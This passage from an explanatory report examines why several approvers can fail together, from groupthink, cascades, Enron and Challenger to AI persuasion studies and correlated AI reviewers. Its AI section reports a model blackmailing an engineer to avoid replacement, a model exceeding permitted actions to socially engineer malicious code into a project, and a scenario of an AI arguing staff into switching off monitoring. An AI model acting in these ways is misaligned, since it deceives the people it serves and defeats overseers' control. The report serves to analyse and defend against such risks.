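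The evidence on leaders is stronger. Groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, groups tended to accept a solution that a directive leader proposed early. Members of these groups privately agreed with their group's solution less than members of other groups did with theirs. So a fraudster who persuades a committee's chair may get approval without convincing the other members.

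Esser also cites an experiment in which groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. It did not test groupthink, and a single experiment is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that requiring everyone's consent always makes a committee more careful.

### Information cascades

Members can also follow each other into a mistake without pressure or loyalty, because other people's votes are evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can happen among perfectly rational people. A cascade begins when a person who has seen others' choices does best to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

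Suppose committee members vote in turn on whether to approve a payment. Each has a separate piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Members hear the earlier votes but not the reasons for them. If the evidence from those votes and a member's own evidence are evenly balanced, the member follows their own.

The first member has only their own evidence and votes accordingly. The second does the same, because if their evidence conflicts with the first vote, the two cancel out. Suppose both have voted to approve, but the third member's evidence points to rejection. That is two pieces of evidence against one, so the third member should also approve. The fourth learns nothing from the third vote, since the third member would have approved either way. The fourth therefore has the same two votes to go on and approves too, as does everyone after that.

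If each member's own evidence is wrong 30% of the time, the first two votes are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and the third member follows them even if their own evidence is correct. The first two votes are both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the two votes cancel out and the third member starts again as if speaking first. A long sequence of votes therefore ends in the wrong answer about 16% of the time (9/(9 + 49)). Adding more members does not reduce this, because their votes add no information. If nine members instead vote secretly and independently, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time.

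Now suppose the committee should reject the payment, but an outsider has persuaded one of the nine members to support it and the others don't know. If the persuaded member speaks first, the second member's evidence has a 30% chance of also being wrong, and then the whole committee approves the payment. Otherwise the two votes cancel out, and the other seven members face roughly the usual risk.

| Nine members | Chance of a wrong decision |
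|---|---|
| Speaking in turn, nobody persuaded | 16% |
| Speaking in turn, persuaded member last | 18% |
| Speaking in turn, persuaded member first | 42% |
| Voting secretly, nobody persuaded | 10% |
| Voting secretly, one member persuaded | 19% |

Speaking first gives a manipulated member far more influence than a single vote should carry, and writing the briefing can give that member even more. If all the members rely on one slanted summary, as Bybit's executives relied on one altered web page, even a secret vote will not protect them.

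Cascades are also fragile, because a cascade of any size may rest on only two pieces of evidence. In the example, two matching votes give odds of about 5.4 to 1 in favor of their answer. If a later member had opposing evidence that was right 90% of the time, that evidence would give odds of 9 to 1 against the answer, and the member should vote against the group. The other members would then have to know that this dissenter's evidence was unusually good.

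Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and then guessed aloud which urn it was for a $2 prize. Cascades formed in just over 70% of the rounds in which the early draws made one possible.

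Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people join cascades for the reasons the theory gives. They found little sign of rational updating, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" predicted choices much better. This is somewhat reassuring, because a member who ignores the earlier votes gives later members new information.

Real committees can also discuss their reasons, so later speakers can judge whether the first two had good evidence. The example is closer to an electronic approval form that lists who has already signed but not what they checked.

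### One ally makes dissent easier

In a cascade, a member has a good reason to change their vote. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in the 1950s that people will also go along with an answer they can see is wrong. Asch asked groups of students which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students were working for him, and on 12 of 18 trials they unanimously gave the same wrong answer. The real participant, who answered near the end, agreed with them on about 37% of those trials. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

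When one of Asch's assistants gave the correct answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors. Even an assistant who gave a worse answer than the majority helped, so breaking the unanimity seems to have mattered more than being right. When an assistant who had been answering correctly joined the majority, errors rose again.

Later work mostly supports Asch. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But when Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023, participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when they could earn money for correct answers. Franzen and Mader did not test the effect of an ally, but Vernon Allen and John Levine did in 1971. They found that even an ally with very thick glasses, who apparently could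 hardly see, reduced conformity, though less than an ally with normal sight did.

A single firm skeptic can therefore be worth more to a committee than one vote, so an attacker has a strong reason to win that person over or keep them out of the meeting. The effect can also help the attacker when a committee is about to reject a bad proposal, because one persuaded member who speaks up for it may encourage another who was wavering.

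### When discussion makes people more certain

Asch's participants often kept their doubts, but discussion can also remove doubt. In group polarization, people who lean one way lean further that way after talking to each other. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after a discussion, while their dislike of Americans grew. People in such a group mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favor. They may also want to appear at least as committed as everyone else.

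Suppose five directors each think an acquisition is slightly better than doing nothing. After an hour of exchanging reasons for it, all five may be enthusiastic. Nobody has hidden a doubt or copied anyone's vote, so a secret ballot after the meeting would only record their enthusiasm. Raven (1998), in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered*, suggests that something similar, a "runaway norm", drove both Kennedy's advisers and Nixon's.

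### Enron's board waives its own rules

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its code of conduct restricted executives from profiting from businesses that dealt with the company. In 1999 and 2000 the board waived this restriction three times so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run investment partnerships that traded with Enron. Fastow stood to gain from the partnerships' side of these deals, while his subordinates negotiated for Enron. Some of the deals helped Enron hide its losses.

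The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined these decisions in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). The directors received the first proposal three days before a special telephone meeting. In that one-hour meeting, they approved it along with a stock split and a new corporate jet. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, had already endorsed Fastow's role. The directors relied on senior executives to review each deal, and believed that Enron's auditors, Arthur Andersen, had examined the arrangement.

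Directors told the investigators that their votes were generally unanimous and that they could remember only two dissents over many years. That could be a symptom of groupthink, but a healthy company's board could just as easily have the same record.

One director acted on a concern, but very cautiously. In October 2000 the board asked its compensation committee to look into what Fastow was earning from the partnerships. The committee's chairman, Charles LeMaistre, asked an Enron executive for figures on the outside income of all senior officers, without naming Fastow, to avoid starting gossip. He didn't receive the figures and eventually dropped the matter. A year later the board learned that Fastow had made about $45 million.

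The record best supports the explanation that Enron's directors relied on the same briefing and trusted other people's checks too much. As in a cascade, they took approval from Lay and the auditors as evidence that the arrangement was safe, although Lay and the auditors both depended heavily on what Enron's managers told them. There is little sign that most directors voted against their private judgment, but they had good reason to deny having had doubts, since shareholders were suing them. Their trust was also partly a choice, because the auditors warned the board's audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting "push[ed] limits", and no director asked for a second opinion.

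### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was well below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints would be too stiff to seal them. They wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest previous launch. Lawrence Mulloy of NASA asked whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch.

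Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk privately for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided in favor of the launch without giving the engineers a vote. When Thiokol rejoined the call, a NASA official asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

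The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds about the launch at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Esser and a colleague later searched the commission's report for evidence of groupthink. They found 88 relevant statements, and about twice as many supported that diagnosis as contradicted it. But the commission was looking for what had gone wrong, so its report would probably contain more signs of bad decision-making than of good.

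The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that NASA's managers followed their rules. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights that ended safely, and engineers and managers had gradually come to accept the damage, a process Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". The engineers' case that night also looked weak by NASA's usual standards, because one of the warmest flights had shown damage too.

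Vaughan convincingly explains why the warning didn't persuade NASA. Her account explains Thiokol's reversal less well, since nobody produced new test results during that half hour. Groupthink doesn't fit the reversal well either, because the engineers stated their objections plainly to everyone on the call. The reversal also wasn't a cascade, because the managers knew the engineers' reasons as well as their conclusion.

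Pressure from a customer and a superior is the explanation that best fits Lund's reversal. His position was somewhat like that of Asch's participants, since he decided last, after the other three managers had favored launching. But he also had a boss to satisfy, and his allies in the room had no vote. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. They had Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch and no reason to ask how its managers had reached it.

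## How well can AI persuade, and could it reach every approver?

Someone who wants a committee's approval usually concentrates on its chair or first speakers, because winning over every member takes too long. An AI system could talk to every member separately on the same morning. The danger depends on how persuasive these conversations are and whether methods that change opinions also work on people whose job is to refuse bad requests.

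### Against debaters and fundraisers

The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI model.

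The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

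| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation. A one-page AI summary may therefore be no more persuasive to an approver than a skilled colleague's memo, but an approver who keeps asking the AI questions is exposed to its full output.

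False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Conversations with the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and conversations with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

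These effects faded. When participants in the policy experiments answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, its effect on donations was also undetectable. But an attacker needs an approver to stay persuaded only until signing.

### When the subject rarely comes up

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a much less alarming result in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 registered US voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, within the margin of error. At the end of the eight weeks, other participants had one openly persuasive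 conversation on the subject, which moved support by 21 points.

The covert arguments had few chances to work. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. The mentions were brief, typically 54 words, compared with 212 in the open argument. Participants whose chats offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more than those participants did.

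Approvers, by contrast, have to consider the request in front of them. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to their situation. Participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been instructed either to present it favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable chatbots moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert arguments (0.034) and about half that of the open attempt (0.36). An assistant that slants its briefing on a subject the reader has to think about can apparently shift opinions in a single sitting.

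### From an opinion to a signature

People have little to lose by changing an opinion or giving away part of a £1 bonus. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions more like workplace approvals. Its 120 online participants talked to an AI about which candidate to hire, which strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and whether to let a coding agent read and change files in their home folder. In two of each person's four tasks, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate.

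Participants who had no other help made the choice the AI steered them toward 65% of the time. This overstates the AI's influence, since some people would have chosen badly anyway, and someone picking at random would hire the weaker of two candidates half the time. The participants were also playing a role, so they did not answer to a real employer or risk their careers.

A request can also come from someone who has spent time building trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment modeled on romance scams, 22 people each exchanged messages for a week with a trained human and an AI posing as a human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them, compared with 18% for the humans. The study was very small, and the two partners recommended different apps, which may account for part of the gap.

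Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI tried to get trained approvers to break a rule of their job. There are workplace experiments on phishing, such as *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which compared AI-written and human-written emails on about 9,000 university employees. But an employee who types a password into a fake page has not weighed a request and decided to approve it.

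There are good reasons to doubt that the results extend to breaches of duty. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an AI's effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, so its skill at changing opinions may not predict what it can get people to do. A missile officer who turned a key without a valid order would know that this was forbidden and could expect severe punishment. However, a stranger's phone call led nearly all of Hofling's nurses to set out to give an overdose.

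How well AI can persuade an approver probably depends on how much discretion the approver has. A manager who approves a bad payment after hearing a convincing case for it has not knowingly broken any duty. The AI only had to change the manager's opinion of the payment, and the experiments measured that kind of persuasion. If a rule forbids payments to any account that nobody has confirmed by telephone, the AI has to persuade the manager to ignore the rule or to believe that an exception applies. The experiments offer little evidence about whether AI can do either.

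### One assistant, several approvers

Suppose a company's treasurer asks an AI assistant to gather figures and draft a proposal to move the company's reserves into a new fund. The finance director asks the same assistant for a summary, and a board member asks it about the main risks. If the assistant left the fund's debts out of the proposal, it may well leave them out of the summary and the answer too. All three people may still believe they checked the proposal independently.

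This doesn't require an attacker who knows who the approvers are. The cause could be a flaw in the assistant's training, a misleading instruction hidden in the fund's brochure, a change made by the assistant's supplier, or a goal that the AI acquired in training and its developers did not intend. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) analyze this last possibility at companies that use their own AI models internally. They point out that persuasion and selective omission can look just like help.

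A single change to an assistant can reach all its users at once. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. They would find it much harder to spot a paragraph missing from an otherwise relevant memo.

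### Messages, evidence and colleagues made to order

An AI can also write to each approver separately. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults rated phishing emails that an AI had written at four levels of detail about their work. The most basic emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed also used the person's name, duties, a coworker and a shared project. With each added level, the convincingness rating rose by about 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, which roughly doubles the odds over the three steps from least to most detailed. However, participants knew the emails were fake, and incorrect or vague details made them more suspicious.

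Personality profiles seem to matter less. Each participant did two tasks in which the AI had a hidden goal. Wachowiak and colleagues gave the AI the participant's profile in one of them, which did not significantly improve its success rate. An attacker probably gains more from knowing an approver's current project than from knowing that the approver is an extrovert. An assistant inside the company would already have the project details and would rarely get them wrong.

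An AI can invent false claims when the facts do not support a request. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models with permission to lie could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. Later corrections reversed the effect, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. Refusals help only if the attacker uses a model that refuses, and corrections help only if somebody notices the falsehood before the approval takes effect.

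The AI can invent people as well as facts. At Arup, one employee saw a meeting of fake colleagues. An AI could instead pose as a supplier to one approver, the supplier's bank to another and a satisfied customer to a third. If the approvers compared notes, they would find that three apparently separate sources agreed. Asking these sources whether they are human may not help. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three leading models that had been instructed to pose as a person, and none disclosed that it was an AI when asked five different questions 20 times each.

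### Bribes, threats and gradual change

Dassanayake and colleagues also consider bribery and blackmail. An AI that employees confide in could learn something compromising about one of them, or it could promise an ambitious employee a share of future gains. They cite simulations published by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer 84% of the time to avoid being replaced. This shows that an old model would make a threat, but the engineer was simulated, so it doesn't show whether a real person would give in.

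The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports a more recent incident, from the institute's own testing that summer. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge exceeded its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Jia Tan had done much the same to the maintainer of xz, but only after two years of useful contributions.

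Threats and bribes are a poor way to influence many approvers, because any one of them may report the attempt. Sincere persuasion is less likely to be reported. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that some employees might come to believe that an AI deserves moral consideration and that the company's restrictions mistreat it. Such employees could loosen the restrictions in good faith.

An AI might also change what a whole team considers normal. In one scenario, an AI earns a reputation for useful safety research and then asks for wider access so it can work faster. When researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it points to its record and argues that delay causes harm. Each exception makes the next seem more normal, and eventually the approvers all accept a lower standard that they never discussed.

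The best available evidence counts against a slow build-up of this kind. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no clear sign that the covert arguments grew more effective over time. But their participants were strangers who each used a chatbot alone, whereas coworkers can pick up a new attitude from one another. NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to accept O-ring damage without anyone setting out to persuade them.

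### Six months for two signatures

The hackers who robbed Drift spent about six months cultivating its staff. According to Crowell & Moring, they took part in working sessions and helped fix minor problems. This effort got them two of five possible signatures. If Drift had required four signatures, the hackers would probably have needed more people or more time.

For an AI, talking to more approvers would add little beyond the cost of computing. When a fraudster approaches approvers one at a time, the first to become suspicious can warn the rest. An AI could approach them all within the same hour, so the warning may arrive after the others have signed.

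AI is not always the cheaper option, however. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* also draws on interviews with 145 people with inside knowledge of scam compounds, where about 87% of the workers write messages to victims. Insiders said in 2024 and 2025 that the gangs had not fully automated this work mainly because the labor of trafficking victims still cost less than access to AI models. The gangs also left the final request for money to their most skilled people. Falling AI prices may have changed the cost comparison since then. The comparison never applied to an assistant that a company already uses, because the company pays for every conversation.

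### The case for doubt

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman AI persuasion, we should see its effects, but we don't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence.

This argument is strong for elections, where a campaign has to reach millions of people who mostly don't want to discuss politics with a chatbot. It is weaker for approvals, because an attacker may need to persuade only two or three people, whose job requires them to read the request and who may ask an assistant to explain it. A successful attack might also look like an ordinary bad decision, so a lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

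Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An approver who accepts a sound argument from an AI has done nothing wrong. But approvers who can't tell true claims from false ones, like the participants in Hackenburg's experiments, will have trouble telling persuasion from manipulation.

Approvers may at least become suspicious, which could make them harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some were given a short warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political views by about half. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

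Merely knowing that the other party is an AI may make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI wrote all the messages, but some participants believed they came from a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. So telling approvers that an assistant might be steering them is probably more useful than labeling its messages as AI-generated.

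The more people an AI approaches, the more likely it is that somebody will notice. If each approver independently has a 20% chance of recognizing and reporting an attempt, an attacker who approaches two has a 36% chance of exposure, and one who approaches five has a 67% chance. But the chance for each approver could be far below 20% if the influence is subtle. Participants in the Velez study's covert group rated their chatbot only 0.13 points higher, on a five-point scale, for "trying to persuade" them. Researchers could detect that difference across hundreds of people, but it would hardly give a single approver reason to report it.

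Trust between people who have met may be the best protection. The human persuaders in Hackenburg's study were all strangers to the participants, and the researchers caution that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. An approver who has worked with a cautious colleague for ten years might reasonably give that colleague's doubts more weight than anything an AI assistant writes.

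An attacker can hire people to gain some of this trust. The Drift hackers sent intermediaries to conferences. The Hacker News reports that helpers of North Korea's fake IT workers recruit people through LinkedIn to appear in job interviews under false identities, and coach them with recordings of their failed interviews. The AI may not need to hire anyone. If it convinces the treasurer, the other approvers will hear its argument in person from a colleague they have trusted for years.

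## What happens to the arithmetic when approvers fail together?

If one AI system or trusted colleague makes the same case to every approver, multiplying the approvers' failure rates makes the risk look far too small. If two approvers each let through 1% of harmful requests and their mistakes were independent, only 1 in 10,000 harmful requests would get past both. But the requests that fool one may also tend to fool the other.

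Statisticians describe this tendency with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the two approvers' mistakes are independent, and 1 if they always fail on the same requests. If each approver fails with probability p, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the risk if approvers fail independently, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. At p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the total is about 0.0031, about 31 times the independent risk. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how correlated approvers' mistakes are when someone is trying to manipulate them.

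Once the first approver has failed, the second fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is about 31% here. The second approver therefore blocks more than two-thirds of the harmful requests that get past the first. An independent second approver would block 99% of them.

Even a slight correlation matters if the approvers are reliable. At p = 0.01, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the risk of a joint failure. Correlation also reduces the benefit of making approvers more reliable. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% would make a joint failure 100 times rarer if the approvers were independent, but only about 10 times rarer at ρ = 0.3.

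A bank that tests its approvers with fake fraudulent requests could also count how often both approve the same one. In 1,000 tests it would expect about three joint failures at ρ = 0.3, but probably none if the approvers were independent. But these tests would only measure the mistakes they share on an ordinary day, not what happens when somebody sets out to deceive them both.

### One campaign aimed at everyone

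A correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often three or more approvers fail together. For that, it helps to model the shared cause. Suppose that a harmful request comes with a campaign to win over every approver with probability c, and that the campaign wins over each of them with probability h. Without a campaign, each approver fails independently with probability p. All n approvers then fail with probability

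c·h^n + (1 − c)·p^n.

With c = 0.01, h = 0.8 and p = 0.01, which are again illustrative, the probability that every approver fails is 0.0065 with two approvers and 0.0033 with five, so adding three approvers only roughly halves the risk.

| Rule | Risk if there are no campaigns | Risk with a 1% chance of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed approver | 1% | 1.8% |
| Two fixed approvers | 0.01% | 0.65% |
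| Five fixed approvers | 1 in 10 billion | 0.33% |
| Any two of five | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.94% |

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from campaigns, even though only 1% of harmful requests involve one. Two independent approvers would bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000, but it would take 21 fixed approvers to do the same. Quorums do particularly badly, because a campaign that persuades 80% of people will nearly always find two or three willing signers among five.

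Under this model, effort seems better directed at making campaigns less successful than at making approvers more reliable on ordinary days. Making approvers ten times more reliable on ordinary days (p = 0.001) lowers the risk with two approvers only from 0.65% to 0.64%. Halving the campaign's success rate to 40% lowers it to 0.17%, which is better than adding three approvers. If AI makes campaigns ten times as common, the risk rises almost tenfold under every rule in the table except the single approver, where it rises about fivefold.

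Nuclear engineers have long used similar models for machines. A reactor may have two backup pumps so that it can survive the loss of one, but a single design flaw or maintenance error can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Some of their models include "shocks" that occur at a certain rate and can disable several components at once, just as one campaign can manipulate several approvers.

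The simplest common-cause model assigns a share β of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components together. If two pumps each fail to start 1% of the time and β is 10%, both fail about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. With a third pump, all three would still fail about 0.10% of the time. To estimate β, engineers look at what the components share, such as their design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. A company could likewise list what its approvers share, including the software they use, the briefings they read and the boss they report to.

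In this model a shared cause disables every component, which corresponds to h = 1. The altered web page came close to this case for Bybit's three signers.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

People who never speak to each other can make the same mistake because they find the same things difficult, so a shared cause of failure doesn't have to be an attacker or a broken component. The best-known test of this comes from software engineering, where some designers of critical systems proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently.

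*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students knew not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases.

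Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Different backgrounds did not prevent this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities. Experience did not prevent it either. The student who had done the most work on this type of system made several of the same mistakes as others. In one shared mistake, students checking whether three points lay on a straight line forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The specification was clear, but they had not thought the geometry through.

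About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the ones that many people make. Similarly, a company's training and vetting may correct approvers' individual bad habits but leave a misconception that they all share, as with the three people who misread the payment settings at Citibank. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyzes this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

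A second program was still useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a typical program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and that a typical pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as independence would predict, but only about a fiftieth as many failures as one program had alone. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the researcher Hatton also found that separately written programs did not fail independently, and later argued that using several could still be worthwhile. Other researchers have questioned an assumption behind that argument.

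Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment has limits. It used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The test cases were also random, whereas a manipulator chooses what to show an approver.

### Hard cases defeat everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why separate work does not guarantee separate failures. For each input, consider the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. This is the input's difficulty. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

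p² + the variance of the difficulty,

where p is the average difficulty. The variance therefore plays the same role as ρp(1 − p) in the correlation formula. The programmers' failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which is almost never true.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time (the average of 0.4² and 0.6²), rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. The coins are correlated only because they share the condition, since neither affects the other.

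The effect is much larger when most cases are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose 98% of harmful requests would fool nobody, and the other 2% would fool half of all approvers. A single approver fails 1% of the time, as before. Two approvers both fail on a quarter of the hard requests, or 0.5% of all requests, which is 50 times the rate if they failed independently.

An attacker who can tell which requests are hard makes this worse by sending only those. Two approvers will then both fail 25% of the time, even though they would both fail only 0.5% of the time in tests with a random mixture of requests. A company that tests its approvers should therefore use the most convincing frauds it can devise, not only the kinds it sees most often.

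By the same reasoning, the campaign model is optimistic in treating approvers as independent once a campaign has begun, each with a separate 20% chance of resisting. Suppose instead that 80% of campaigns have a story that convinces everyone, and the other 20% have one that convinces nobody. Each approver still gives in 80% of the time, but the risk is about 0.8% whether there are two approvers or fifty. Real campaigns probably fall between these two cases, because some people will know facts that disprove a story others believe.

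In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it takes 17 versions of a program to make a wrong majority rarer than one in a billion, though a designer who assumed independent failures would think five were enough. Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable if more than half of all programmers would mishandle some inputs, because the majority of a larger group is then more likely to get those inputs wrong. This can't happen when every approver must consent, because requiring one more signature never makes approval easier.

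### Juries that agree too often

The same question arises for juries and committees that decide by majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each member votes independently and is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty.

Adding members doesn't make the majority more accurate if everybody relies on the same evidence. If all the members vote according to one briefing that is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, whether there are nine of them or nine thousand.

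In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusion still holds for correlated votes if the average correlation is low enough, so large groups can tolerate some shared influences. But Kaniovski (2008) showed that, under one way of modeling correlated votes, enlarging a jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which further members help. A company that goes from three approvers to five may still be below that size, so the change could make its approvals less reliable.

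How the votes are counted can also matter. In 1986 Guillermo Owen argued that if members fall into groups whose votes are correlated, it may be better for each group to vote internally and then cast a single vote. Suppose five of nine committee members work in the same office and read the same briefing. A misleading briefing could give the wrong side a majority by itself. If the office had one vote and the other four members had one each, the wrong side would also need the votes of at least two of those four.

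### AI reviewers share mistakes too

An AI reviewer never gets tired, and a company can add another cheaply. But measurements so far suggest that the failures of models from different developers are far from independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; random picks would have matched 33% of the time. One pair of models from different companies agreed on more than 99% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

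These figures describe what happens after both models have failed. An approver that can only say yes or no can be wrong about a request in just one way, so what matters is how often both approvers fail on the same request. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that also counts how often models are right together and adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy. They too found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. Models grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore be too lenient with work by a similar AI.

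Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this to a number of independent votes:

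n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

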